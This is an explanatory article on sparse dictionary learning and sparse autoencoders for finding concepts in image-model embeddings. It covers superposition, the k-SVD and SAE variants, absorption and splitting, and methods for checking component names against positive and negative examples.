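# Finding concepts in model embeddings with sparse dictionaries, and testing whether they are real

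## Embeddings as sums of a few concepts

Sparse dictionary learning is a method for working out what information a trained neural network extracts from its inputs. Many networks that process images first turn each picture into a list of numbers, its embedding, and then compute their output (a class, a caption, a redrawn picture) from that list. A sparse dictionary is a large set of directions in the space of embeddings, which an algorithm chooses so that each embedding is a sum of just a few of them. Researchers look at the images in which one direction is strongest and name the direction after what those images share, such as "wears sunglasses". Naming a concept is much less work than showing that it is in the embeddings and doesn't come from the way someone chose or labelled the examples.

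### Why the single numbers are hard to read

An embedding is a list of a few hundred to a few thousand numbers. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) gives 300 as typical for word2vec, an early model of word meaning, and 768 for CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions. The obvious way to read such a list is one number at a time, for example by sorting photographs by their 41st number and looking at what the top ones have in common.

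For many embeddings, there is no reason to expect individual numbers to correspond to concepts. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix M, and the next layer first multiplies by the inverse of M, the numbers in the embedding change but the model's outputs do not. The model's behaviour therefore gives no reason to prefer the original numbers over the new ones. This argument fails where the network applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, such as a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. These numbers are called neurons, but they can be hard to interpret too. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such a neuron is called *polysemantic*.

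This problem is worse in some networks than in others. For language models, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn a dictionary. For image models, the evidence favors dictionaries. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) reports online experiments with 481 people on two image classifiers. Participants found a common visual pattern more reliably in the images that most strongly activated a dictionary direction than in those that most strongly activated a neuron. The gap grew in deeper layers, where embeddings usually come from.

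### Directions with meaning

Even if single numbers in an embedding have no meaning, a pattern across all of them might. The best-known example is the smile vector from *Sampling Generative Networks* (White, 2016), which used networks that turn faces into embeddings and then use a decoder to turn embeddings back into faces. White computed the vector by taking the average embedding of smiling faces in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with attribute labels, and subtracting the average embedding of faces without a smile. Adding this vector to the embedding of a solemn face makes the decoder produce that face smiling.

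The same vector can also score an embedding for smiling. The score is the dot product of the two (multiply the two lists number by number, then add up the results). A cut-off on that score classified 87% of faces correctly with one type of network and 68% with another, in a dataset where about half the faces smile.

But removing a smile with White's first smile vector also made the face more masculine. In CelebA, smiling women make up 31% of the images and smiling men 17%, while the unsmiling faces split almost evenly between women and men. The difference between the two groups' averages therefore included some gender as well as the smile, and White corrected this by repeating images until the groups balanced. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns of the same contamination in directions that researchers extract from contrasting texts.

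The *linear representation hypothesis* generalises from the smile to everything else. In the form that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use, the embedding h of an input x is

h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)·w₁ + ρ₂(x)·w₂ + …

where each w is a fixed direction belonging to one concept and ρ(x) is how strongly x has that concept. The relation between pixels and concepts can be as complicated as one likes. Only the last step, from concepts to embedding, has to be a plain weighted sum.

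If embeddings are sums of concepts, the embeddings of two objects pictured separately should add up to roughly the embedding of an image showing both. Klindt and colleagues tested this by generating an image of an elephant, one of a pink ball, and one of both together. In the embeddings of a standard image network, the first two added up to something close to the third. Over ten such examples, the match was clearly better than a baseline (p < 10⁻⁵), while adding the raw pixels did no better than the baseline. Ten examples is a small sample. A pure sum also can't distinguish "blue triangle and red square" from "blue square and red triangle", so any network that tells these apart must encode something more.

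Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) ran a broader test in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, with mixed results. They paired images of two things with images of three things and subtracted the embeddings, separately for handwritten digits, raised fingers, rendered spheres and dots. They did the same for nine other changes, such as clean to dirty. If a change has its own direction, the differences should line up. Across 46 image models, differences within one kind of picture lined up better than random differences in 99.1% of tests, but a direction from one kind of picture carried over to another in only 52.2%. The carry-over rate was 99.3% for dog to horse and 18.3% for dry to wet. It also varied by model. The direction from two to three carried over for all twelve ordered pairs of picture kinds in CLIP, but for only four in a classifier trained on category labels.

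The alignment is loose even within one kind of picture. For handwritten digits in that classifier, the average cosine was 0.45, where 1 would mean identical directions. So a dictionary for such a model could well contain one component for three fingers and another for the digit 3, but none for the number three in general.

Some concepts may not fit on a single direction. The angle from which one sees an object, for example, returns to its start after a full turn, which a straight line can't do. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) therefore lets a concept occupy several dimensions and studies its shape within them. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites a similar proposal for the dictionaries of vision models.

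### More directions than dimensions

In *Decoding The Thought Vector* (2016), Gabriel Goh suggested that if directions have meanings, an embedding may be just a sum of a few of them. He called these directions atoms. The embedding of a man with short hair and sunglasses would be the sum of the "man", "short hair" and "sunglasses" atoms, each with its own strength, and every other atom in the dictionary would have a strength of zero. These strengths are called codes. Goh compares this to tagging, where each picture gets a handful of tags from a long list.

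A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but there are far more than 768 things to notice in photographs. *Superposition* is the idea that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap. Overlapping directions interfere with each other less when each embedding contains only a few concepts.

Superposition works as long as few concepts occur together. The smallest instructive example has three concepts in a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. If one concept is present at strength 1, taking the dot product with each direction gives 1 for that concept and −½ for the other two. A ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, so all three strengths are recovered exactly. If two concepts are present at strength 1, each is recovered at only half strength. If all three are present equally, their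 directions cancel and the result is the zero vector, the same as when no concept is present.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained a small network to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually all active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was rarely active, it stored more than two, in directions that were not all at right angles. These were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and it is a hypothesis that real networks do the same.

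Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives an estimate of how many concepts an embedding can represent when only a few are active at once. According to Klindt and colleagues, one can recover K active concepts out of N from an embedding of M numbers if M exceeds roughly K·log(N/K). Ignoring constant factors, 100 active concepts out of 100,000 need about 691 numbers, which would fit into CLIP's 768. The guarantee assumes that one already knows the concepts' directions, but someone studying a trained model has to estimate them from the same embeddings.

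Shi and colleagues caution that a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition. If two concepts start out aligned with separate neurons and their directions are rotated together by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both concepts, although the directions are still at right angles. Shi and colleagues also caution that how much of a concept can be recovered depends on the type of readout. When two independent, equally frequent on-off concepts share one dimension and point in opposite directions, the best linear readout explains only half the variance of each, however rare they are, while a ReLU readout becomes nearly perfect as they get rarer. A poor linear readout is therefore weak evidence that a concept is missing.

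### Goh's study

Researchers had been decomposing word embeddings into sparse sums for some years before 2016, when Goh ran the full procedure on deep networks that process images. Goh collected the embeddings of many inputs, learned a dictionary from them with the k-SVD algorithm, decomposed individual embeddings into its atoms, and interpreted each atom by looking at the images whose embeddings contained it. The networks needed no special training.

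The first was an autoencoder for CelebA faces, a network that compresses a face and redraws it. Goh could check an atom by adding it to a face's embedding and looking at the redrawn picture. He found atoms for head angle, lighting, facial hair, accessories and expression and, less expectedly, for face shape and for the forehead and hair. Rebuilding a face atom by atom gave a generic face first and the recognisable details later. He also retrieved all faces with a given atom. One search returned faces lit strongly from the front, another returned people in sunglasses, and a third returned what Goh called fans of heavy metal music.

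The last of these names is questionable because a photograph can't show a person's taste in music. Presumably the faces shared some look, perhaps hair or lighting, and Goh went beyond it in naming them, perhaps as a joke.

The second network, NeuralTalk2, captions photographs by turning each one into an embedding and the embedding into a sentence. For a picture that it captioned "a woman is holding a cat in a kitchen", the decomposition contained atoms that Goh named "dog", "holding a cat", "woman at counter" and "girl/woman and cake". Goh describes the animal as a dog, so the atoms describe the photograph better than the caption does. Another picture showed Lego figures next to a keyboard, but its caption mentioned only computer equipment. The embedding contained an atom for keyboards and one that Goh had named "skateboarder", so it held some information about the figures that the caption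 left out.

Goh's evidence is suggestive and informal. He named the atoms himself, chose which to show, left out two with small weights that he considered misclassifications, and didn't report how many atoms in either dictionary made sense. One atom seemed to correspond to counts up to four but also turned "airplanes" into "knives", which he could not explain. Unlike most of the caption atoms, the face atoms had meaningful negative ends. He left open whether these networks really represent images as sparse sums or whether a sparse sum is only a convenient approximation.

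Researchers have continued to use this recipe. *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* (2018) applied it to sentences, expanding 500-dimensional embeddings into codes over 2,000 atoms. *Finding Monosemantic Subspaces and Human-Compatible Interpretations in Vision Transformers through Sparse Coding* (2025) applied a modified k-SVD to CLIP.

### In what sense a component is a cluster

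An atom and its codes make up a *component*. People often describe a component as a cluster of images, which is accurate if the clusters are soft. *K-SVD* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006), which introduced the algorithm Goh used, treats ordinary clustering as an extreme form of sparse coding in which each example uses exactly one atom, with a code of 1. Without these two restrictions, a component still groups the inputs on which it is active, but an input can belong to several groups, and to some more strongly than others.

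The comparison can mislead because an atom is only one ingredient of its group's members, whereas the centre of an ordinary cluster is their average and looks like them. Members that share an atom may differ in everything else. For example, the sunglasses group can contain a bearded man on a beach and a woman at a night club. Membership also depends on the rest of the dictionary. If the dictionary gains an atom that covers beards and sunglasses together, some bearded men will probably leave the sunglasses group, even though their photographs and embeddings are unchanged.

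### Three claims behind "the concept is real"

If a component is named "wears sunglasses", calling that concept real may mean that the embeddings contain a recurring structure along the component's direction, which the algorithm did not impose on them. It may also mean that the name is accurate, so that the component is active on sunglasses and not on every dark patch near the eyes. Or it may mean that the model uses the pattern, so that removing it would change the output in the way the name suggests.

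Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. Goh's "skateboarder" atom responded to something in the Lego photograph, but its name was wrong for that image and it had no visible effect on the caption. His face experiments come closer to showing use, since adding an atom to an embedding changed what the decoder drew. But this only shows what the decoder can respond to, which may differ from what it relies on for ordinary faces. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim, and one of their distinctions bears on existence. Being able to read a concept's value from the embedding doesn't mean we have found the direction the network uses to represent it, because quite different dictionaries can carry the same information.

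An apparent concept can also be a *labelling artefact*, the product of how people chose, named or annotated the examples. There are four common sources:

- The choice of examples can settle the name in advance, as with the words that Klindt and colleagues use to make the point: "apple" beside "orange" suggests fruit, and "apple" beside "android" suggests operating systems.
- The namer and the judge can share a bias, a risk in pipelines like the one that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, where language models both write the names and evaluate them.
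- A search through thousands of components will turn up matches by luck, since out of 10,000 components with no relation to a label about 500 will pass a test at the 5% level unless one tightens the threshold, as Sonthalia and colleagues did for their many comparisons.
- The labels themselves can be confounded with something else, as when White built a vector to remove blur from CelebA faces and found that it also brightened them, apparently because annotators had tended to mark dark photographs as blurry.

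## How the dictionary is learned

Goh learned his dictionaries with k-SVD, but most researchers now train sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Both methods search for a set of atoms that can rebuild each embedding by combining only a few of them. They use no labels or names, so neither method selects atoms for matching human concepts.

### The objective

Write h for an embedding, D for the dictionary with atoms d₁, d₂, …, and z for the codes of h. The rebuilt embedding is Dz = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …. *Sparse coding*, in its strictest form, chooses the atoms and all the codes so as to

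minimise the sum of ‖h − Dz‖² over all embeddings,

where each embedding has at most k non-zero codes and each atom has length 1. Here ‖h − Dz‖² is the squared distance between the embedding and its rebuilt version.

The limit on non-zero codes is essential because a dictionary usually has more atoms than the embedding has dimensions. Without the limit, almost any such dictionary could rebuild every embedding perfectly, in infinitely many ways. The condition on atom length only fixes the scale, since doubling an atom and halving its codes gives the same reconstruction.

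Researchers usually report the remaining error as *explained variance*:

R² = 1 − (sum of ‖h − Dz‖²) / (sum of ‖h − average embedding‖²).

The reconstruction score is 1 when every embedding is reproduced perfectly and 0 when every embedding is replaced with the average. A high score doesn't show that the atoms are concepts. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) warns that, for a fixed number of active codes, the dictionary with the best reconstruction can have atoms that mix several concepts.

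All practical methods are approximate because solving the problem exactly is infeasible. Even with the atoms fixed, there are more than 10⁴² ways to choose 16 of 3,072 atoms for a single embedding, and no known method reliably avoids this combinatorial explosion.

### k-SVD, and k-means as a special case

k-SVD starts from an initial dictionary and alternates between two steps. The first step keeps the atoms fixed and finds codes for each embedding, often by *orthogonal matching pursuit*:

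1. Take the dot product of the embedding with every atom and select the atom with the largest one, ignoring the sign.
2. Fit the codes of all atoms selected so far together, so that they rebuild the embedding as closely as possible.
3. Subtract the rebuilt version from the embedding. What is left is the residual.
4. Repeat with the residual in place of the embedding, until k atoms are active.

The second step updates the atoms one at a time. To update an atom, k-SVD takes the embeddings that use it and subtracts the contributions of all other atoms. It then replaces the atom with the direction that best fits what remains, and recomputes the atom's codes. A standard matrix calculation, the singular value decomposition (SVD), finds this direction and gives the algorithm its name. For example, if two embeddings use the atom and the subtraction leaves (1, 1) and (2, 2), the new atom is (0.71,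 0.71) and its codes are 1.41 and 2.83. Embeddings that didn't use the atom still don't use it, so the codes stay sparse.

Earlier algorithms also alternated between codes and atoms, but held the codes fixed while they changed the atoms. Aharon and colleagues changed an atom and its codes together, which speeds up convergence.

This procedure becomes k-means clustering if we set k = 1, fix the one active code at 1 and drop the condition on length. The error for an embedding is then its squared distance to the chosen atom, so the first step assigns each embedding to the nearest atom, which serves as a cluster centre. With no other atoms to subtract, the second step replaces each atom with the average of the embeddings assigned to it, because the average is the point with the smallest total squared distance to them.

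*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) cites a 2023 experiment on an image network in which k-means, a special case of dictionary learning, beat SAEs on quantitative measures of interpretability.

For a long time k-SVD was too slow for large models. In *DB-KSVD*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) estimate that a basic version would need over 30 days to learn 4,096 atoms from 2.6 million language model embeddings. Their version updates many atoms in parallel on batches of data and takes about 8 minutes. It finds codes by plain matching pursuit, which skips the joint refit in step 2 of the list above.

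### An example by hand

With three atoms in the plane, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), the embedding h = (1.1, 0.8) equals 0.5·d₁ + 1·d₃. Can we recover the codes 0.5 and 1 from h and the atoms?

The dot products of h with the three atoms are 1.1, 0.8 and 1.3, so orthogonal matching pursuit selects d₃ first, with a code of 1.3. The residual is (1.1, 0.8) − 1.3·(0.6, 0.8) = (0.32, −0.24). Its dot products with the atoms are 0.32, −0.24 and 0, so the algorithm selects d₁ next. Fitting both codes together gives 0.5 for d₁ and 1 for d₃, which are the codes we started from. Plain matching pursuit keeps the code for d₃ at 1.3 and gives d₁ a code of 0.32, which leaves an error of (0, −0.24).

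However, we can't confirm from h alone that this answer is right, because 1.1·d₁ + 0.8·d₂ also rebuilds h exactly with two codes. In a plane, any two atoms that don't lie on the same line through the origin can rebuild any embedding, so allowing two active codes is no restriction here.

Valentin and colleagues cite a general condition, k < ½(1 + 1/μ), under which the codes are unique and a pursuit method will find them. The *coherence* μ is the largest dot product, ignoring sign, between two different atoms. In the example μ is 0.8, so k must be below 1.125, and the guarantee holds only for a single active code.

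### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE replaces the search for codes with a small network that computes them directly. It has an encoder and a decoder:

z = σ(Wh + b₁)

ĥ = Dz + b₂

The matrix W has one row of weights per component, b₁ and b₂ are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets most codes to zero. The columns of D are again the atoms. Gradient descent adjusts W, D, b₁ and b₂ together to bring the rebuilt embedding ĥ close to h. The codes of a standard SAE are zero or positive, whereas k-SVD also allows negative codes.

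The variants differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The *L1 penalty* adds λ·(|z₁| + |z₂| + …) to the loss, with a ReLU as σ. The condition on the atoms' length matters here, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the atoms longer and the codes smaller. The penalty also shrinks codes below their correct values. If only one atom is active and its dot product with the embedding is s, the loss is lowest at a code of s − λ/2 instead of s.

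*TopK* needs no penalty because it keeps only the k largest codes and sets the rest to zero. A photograph of a blank wall therefore gets as many codes as one of a street market. *BatchTopK* fixes only the average number of codes per image. Suppose k is 2 and a batch has two images, a plain one with candidate codes 5, 1 and 0.5 and a busy one with 4, 3 and 2. TopK keeps two codes for each image, while BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, one from the plain image and three from the busy one. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison within the batch, so an image's codes don't depend on the other images in its batch.

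*JumpReLU* learns a separate threshold for each component, sets codes below it to zero, and leaves codes above it unchanged. With a threshold of 1, a value of 1.3 stays 1.3, whereas a ReLU with an offset of −1 would reduce it to 0.3. JumpReLU still needs a penalty during training to limit the number of active codes.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *Matryoshka* SAE, which changes the reconstruction error instead. It divides the components into ordered blocks and adds up the errors from rebuilding the embedding with the first block alone, with the first two blocks, and so on up to the full dictionary. Because the first block has to rebuild the embedding reasonably well by itself, it tends to contain general concepts, and later blocks add detail. This change works with any of the other rules, and the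 paper's main experiments used BatchTopK.

The choice of variant can change what the dictionary contains. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several SAEs directly on images of handwritten digits, with 1,000 atoms and about 10 active codes. The most frequently active atoms of the L1 version looked like whole digits, while those of the TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU versions looked like pen strokes. Both are reasonable descriptions of a digit, so it would be a mistake to treat either set as the only correct one. All of these SAEs also learned an atom close to the negative of the learned offset. This atom appears to be a by-product of the architecture, so a name based on its top images would not describe a real concept.

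### What one pass loses

A standard SAE computes each code with one fixed formula, a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding followed by a cut-off. In the worked example, suppose the encoder's weights are simply the atoms. The candidate codes are then the dot products 1.1, 0.8 and 1.3, and TopK with k = 2 keeps the first and the third. Because d₁ and d₃ overlap, this counts part of the embedding twice:

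| Method | Code of d₁ | Code of d₃ | Rebuilt embedding | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit | 0.5 | 1.0 | (1.10, 0.80) | 0 |
| Matching pursuit, two steps | 0.32 | 1.3 | (1.10, 1.04) | 0.058 |
| One pass, TopK | 1.1 | 1.3 | (1.88, 1.04) | 0.666 |

Training would find better weights than these, but no weights give the correct codes for every combination of atoms. The correct code of d₁ for an embedding (x, y) is x − 0.75y if the embedding is made from d₁ and d₃, but x if it is made from d₁ and d₂. A single row of W can compute only one of these formulas.

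O'Neill and colleagues proved more generally that if there are more concepts than dimensions and two or more can be active at once, a one-pass encoder of this kind can't recover all the codes correctly, even when a slower method could. The difference between its codes and the best ones is called the *amortisation gap*. In their experiments on synthetic data, more elaborate encoders found the codes more accurately for little extra computation. For GPT-2, a language model, an encoder with additional layers also gave more interpretable components. One can also keep the atoms of a trained SAE and search for better codes afterwards.

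Better codes may not always be what we want. One reason Bricken and colleagues gave for choosing SAEs, quoted in a post by Stanford AI Lab, was that iterative methods might be "too strong" and find things in the embeddings that the model can't access. That would weaken a claim that the model uses a concept, but not a claim that the embeddings contain it.

Costa and colleagues address the gap by building matching pursuit into the SAE. Their MP-SAE has no separate encoder weights. At each step, it selects the atom with the largest dot product with the residual and subtracts that atom's contribution, as in the second row of the table. Extra steps never increase the error, and users can change the number of steps after training. On the handwritten digits, MP-SAE rebuilt images more accurately than four standard SAEs at every sparsity level tested. Its atoms overlapped more overall than those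 of the other SAEs, but the atoms it selected for any single image overlapped less. Early steps tended to select whole-digit shapes, and later steps added strokes.

A companion paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), tested MP-SAE on a synthetic tree of concepts. Directions at different levels of the tree were at right angles, while directions within a level could overlap. MP-SAE preserved both relations, and the other SAEs, including a Matryoshka version, did not. The test somewhat favors MP-SAE, which was designed for this structure. The paper also applied MP-SAE to real image models. In CLIP, MP-SAE found components shared between images and captions that standard encoders missed.

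Valentin and colleagues compared their k-SVD with an SAE on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, using embeddings from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. Both methods had 4,096 atoms and 32 active codes. k-SVD had slightly higher explained variance (0.817 against 0.794) and about the same score for automatic naming (0.802 against 0.797). The SAE was better at predicting an image's class from a single component (0.932 against 0.893). Valentin and colleagues suggest that both methods may be close to the theoretical limit. The result at least suggests that SAEs solve the sparse coding problem well, but both methods would share any fault in the objective itself.

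### Whole images and patches

Each of those embeddings described an entire photograph. Networks like DINOv2 also produce an embedding for each patch, a small square of the image. The version that Mencattini and colleagues used divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 16 by 16 patches, which gives 256 patch embeddings.

With whole-image embeddings, a component has one code per photograph, which is convenient for labels such as "wears sunglasses" but doesn't show where the sunglasses are. With patch embeddings, the codes form a map that shows whether the component is active on the sunglasses or on the hair next to them. However, ranking whole images then requires a rule for combining 256 codes per image. Mencattini and colleagues add them up, which favours images where the object is large. A dictionary learned from patches may also use many atoms for textures and edges, which a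 whole-image embedding may contain only weakly.

Patches also give far more data, since 1.3 million photographs contain over 300 million patches. But neighbouring patches are similar, so 256 patches from one photograph provide less information than 256 separate photographs.

Standard SAEs do not use this similarity. Their loss is a sum over separate patches, so shuffling the patches of an image leaves it unchanged, and it does not penalise a component for being active on scattered parts of a sofa instead of all of it. Mencattini and colleagues argue that this contributes to holes in some components' maps. Their Spatial-SAE divides the components into a smooth group, for content that extends over several patches, and a local group, for edges and small objects. It computes a patch's smooth codes from its neighbours alone, then uses the local codes to account for what is left. Two additional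 penalties encourage neighbouring patches to have similar smooth codes and different local codes.

Spatial-SAE recovered known concepts from synthetic data better than a standard SAE in about 288 of 300 settings on average across four sparsity rules. The settings were 60 spatial layouts with five random seeds each. Spatial-SAE did better in all 300 with TopK and BatchTopK, and in about 257 with the L1 penalty.

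This comparison was not quite fair, because Spatial-SAE received the smooth and local parts of the synthetic data separately, while the standard SAE received only their sum. In a follow-up with TopK, receiving the parts separately won 98–99% of the time even without the spatial penalties. Adding weak penalties improved the results further in over 90% of settings, so the penalties do seem to help, but by less than one would infer from the 288 wins.

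With real images, the model has to separate the two parts itself. The table gives results for TopK on ADE20K, a set of photographs in which people have marked each object's area. Concept match is how well the best single component for each class covers the marked area, as a percentage of the score of a linear classifier trained on the labels.

| Active codes per patch | Standard SAE: explained variance | Standard SAE: concept match | Spatial-SAE: explained variance | Spatial-SAE: concept match |
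| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 61.1% | 58.0% | 45.1% | 67.0% |
| 16 | 70.4% | 57.5% | 52.4% | 65.4% |
| 32 | 78.1% | 56.1% | 57.5% | 63.0% |
| 64 | 83.3% | 52.6% | 61.1% | 61.0% |
| 128 | 87.3% | 48.3% | 64.9% | 58.9% |
| 256 | 91.2% | 48.0% | 69.1% | 57.3% |

With the same number of active codes, Spatial-SAE matches the labelled concepts better than a standard SAE but reproduces much less of the embeddings. At 16 codes, its concept match is 8 points higher and its explained variance is 18 points lower. Most of the advantage disappears when the two models have similar explained variance. Spatial-SAE with 256 codes and the standard SAE with 16 both explain about 70% of the variance and have almost the same concept match. At 61.1% explained variance, Spatial-SAE is ahead by 3 points but uses eight times as many codes.

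Mencattini and colleagues point out that the loss is greatest for detail that changes quickly from patch to patch, and argue that concepts are mostly found in detail that changes more slowly. This is plausible for walls, grass and sofas, but less clear for sunglasses, which may cover only a few patches.

### Choosing the size and the sparsity

Training a dictionary requires choosing how many atoms it has and how many codes are active per embedding. Nobody knows the right numbers for a real model, but there are theoretical limits on what can be recovered.

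One limit is the amount of data. Valentin and colleagues cite a result that the number of embeddings needed grows at least with the square of the number of atoms, under simplifying assumptions about the codes and the noise. Doubling the dictionary therefore takes four times as much data. The other limit comes from the coherence condition. With 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, μ can't be lower than about 0.033, so the guarantee covers at most 15 active codes, and this maximum grows only with the square root of the dimension. (The Stanford AI Lab post has both of these relations the wrong way round.)

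Researchers often use more codes than the guarantee covers, as Valentin and colleagues did with 32. This may not be a problem, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. But the atoms in learned dictionaries are also far from ideally spread out. On a language model, k-SVD produced many pairs of nearly parallel atoms, and there is little basis for deciding which atom in such a pair an embedding contains.

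In practice, people train dictionaries with several settings and compare them. Explained variance alone isn't enough to choose between them because, as the table shows, it rises with every additional code while the concept match falls. Mencattini and colleagues chose 16 codes because this explained more variance than 8 did and kept at least 98% of each standard SAE's best concept match. This is sensible, but because they used the ADE20K labels to choose the model, those labels are no longer a fully independent check on it. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on a second labelled dataset, COCO-Stuff, without changing the settings.

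More atoms also reduce the error, but a larger dictionary is not necessarily more complete, as the next example shows.

### Why splitting and absorption lower the loss

Suppose a model has a direction p for "dog" and a direction q for "poodle", both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The embedding of a poodle is p + q, and the embedding of any other dog is p.

The desired dictionary has the atoms p and q and rebuilds a poodle with two codes of 1. Replacing q with the combined atom (p + q)/√2 gives a second dictionary, which rebuilds a poodle with a single code of 1.41 and other dogs as before. Both dictionaries have zero error, but for a poodle the second has one active code instead of two and an L1 penalty of 1.41λ instead of 2λ. The second dictionary therefore has the lower loss, although its "dog" component is inactive on poodles. This problem is called *absorption*. The name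 "dog" would look right for almost all of the component's top images, even though the component misses every poodle.

A better encoder doesn't help with this. Given the second dictionary, matching pursuit selects the combined atom first, because its dot product with the poodle embedding is 1.41 and p's is 1. After that, nothing remains for p to reconstruct.

In *splitting*, the general component disappears entirely. Suppose three equally common dog breeds have the embeddings p + q₁, p + q₂ and p + q₃, where p is the direction for "dog" and all four directions are at right angles to each other. If the dictionary has only one atom for dogs, the best choice is (3p + q₁ + q₂ + q₃)/√12, which is mostly "dog" and reproduces two-thirds of the squared length of the embeddings. If it has three atoms, using one for each breed gives perfect reconstruction with one code per image. Adding a fourth atom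 for dogs in general would reduce neither the error nor the number of codes. The three-atom dictionary therefore has a lower loss than the one-atom dictionary, even though it has no component for "dog".

A dictionary with enough atoms can also learn combinations of independent concepts instead of the concepts themselves. For example, a red triangle needs two codes if "red" and "triangle" have separate atoms, but only one if "red triangle" has its own atom.

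These effects occur in trained SAEs. Bussmann and colleagues generated data from a known tree of concepts, and a standard SAE learned parent components that stopped firing when a child concept was present. In a small language model, an SAE with 300 components had one that fired on female words, including the name "Lily". An SAE with 1,000 components had a separate one for "Lily", and its general component for female words no longer fired on the name. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measured absorption in a larger language model, using the first letters of words, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs.

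The Matryoshka loss discourages absorption. Suppose p is in the first block and the second atom is in a later one. On a poodle, the first block's squared error is 1 if p is active and 2 if p is inactive, because the block then reconstructs nothing. Absorption now lowers the penalty by 0.59λ but raises the reconstruction error by 1, so it reduces the total loss only if λ is above about 1.7. In the experiment with the known tree, the Matryoshka SAE's parent components stayed active when their children were present. On a larger language model, the Matryoshka SAE also had less absorption than standard SAEs, though its reconstruction was slightly worse.

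Valentin and colleagues added the same nesting to k-SVD. Scores for absorption and automatic naming improved and some others got slightly worse, much as with SAEs. This fits the idea that the problem lies in the objective, not the algorithm. Nesting is only a partial fix. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that it doesn't guarantee that the same useful components appear at another sparsity level or in another training run.

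## Reading a component from its positive and negative examples

Training gives each component an atom and a code for every image, but no name. People usually name a component by looking at the images with the highest codes. These are a small, unusual subset of the images that activate the component, so a name that fits them may not fit the rest.

### Looking past the top images

The viewer first sorts a large collection of images by the component's code and uses the top nine or sixteen to choose a tentative name for the component. The viewer then divides the other images on which the component is active into bands by code, looks at a random sample from each band down to the weakest, and finally looks at some images on which the component is inactive. Checking how often the component is active also helps, since a component for sunglasses should not be active on half of all photographs.

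Suppose a component is active on 1,000 of 50,000 photographs, and the top nine all show people in sunglasses. "Wears sunglasses" seems the obvious name. The viewer then samples 40 images from each of three bands:

| Band | Active images in band | Sunglasses | Something else dark over the eyes | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest codes | 100 | 36 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Middle codes | 300 | 16 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
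| Lowest codes | 600 | 6 of 40 | 26 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

Weighting each band by its size gives an estimate that 30% of the active images show sunglasses (0.1 × 90% + 0.3 × 40% + 0.6 × 15%). Pooling the 120 sampled images without weights would give 48%, which is too high because the top band is overrepresented.

The top nine images were still informative, because if sunglasses had nothing to do with the size of the code, nine active images would all show them only about once in 50,000 tries. But "dark area over the eyes" is a better name for the component, since 85% of the active images have something dark there, such as ski goggles, a heavy fringe or the shadow of a hat. Images with sunglasses may have the highest codes only because sunglasses are the darkest of these.

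The inactive images can also test the new name. If 2% of them, or 980 photographs, show sunglasses, the component misses 77% of all the sunglasses in the collection. A random sample of 40 inactive images would probably include at most one of these photographs, so the viewer has to search for them, for example by caption. If most show pale or mirrored lenses, this supports the new name. If the lenses are as dark as those in the top images, the new name is incomplete too.

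One could also keep the old name and apply it only to the highest band. It would then be right 90% of the time but cover only 7% of the sunglasses.

### Three meanings of "negative example"

People use "negative example" to mean an image whose code is zero, a near miss, or an image at the opposite end of a component whose codes can be negative. Each kind rules out different mistakes in reading the component.

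Random images where a component's code is zero rule out names that are too general. In a collection of celebrity portraits, "face" fits the top images of every component, but it also fits the images where the code is zero.

A near miss resembles the top images but does not activate the component. Near misses help distinguish between properties that occur together in the top images. If the top images all show people in sunglasses on a beach, useful comparisons are people on the same beach without sunglasses and people wearing sunglasses indoors. If the indoor photographs do not activate the component, "wears sunglasses" is too broad a name.

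With a standard SAE, one can find near misses by looking for images whose candidate codes fall just below the cut-off, before it sets them to zero. A code of zero does not always mean that the property is absent. TopK drops a candidate code if k other components have larger ones, so a photo of a man in sunglasses on a busy street may get a sunglasses code of zero because the components for the traffic have larger codes. Absorption can also produce a zero, for example if a separate component covers aviator sunglasses. It helps to check which other components are active on the near miss before changing the name.

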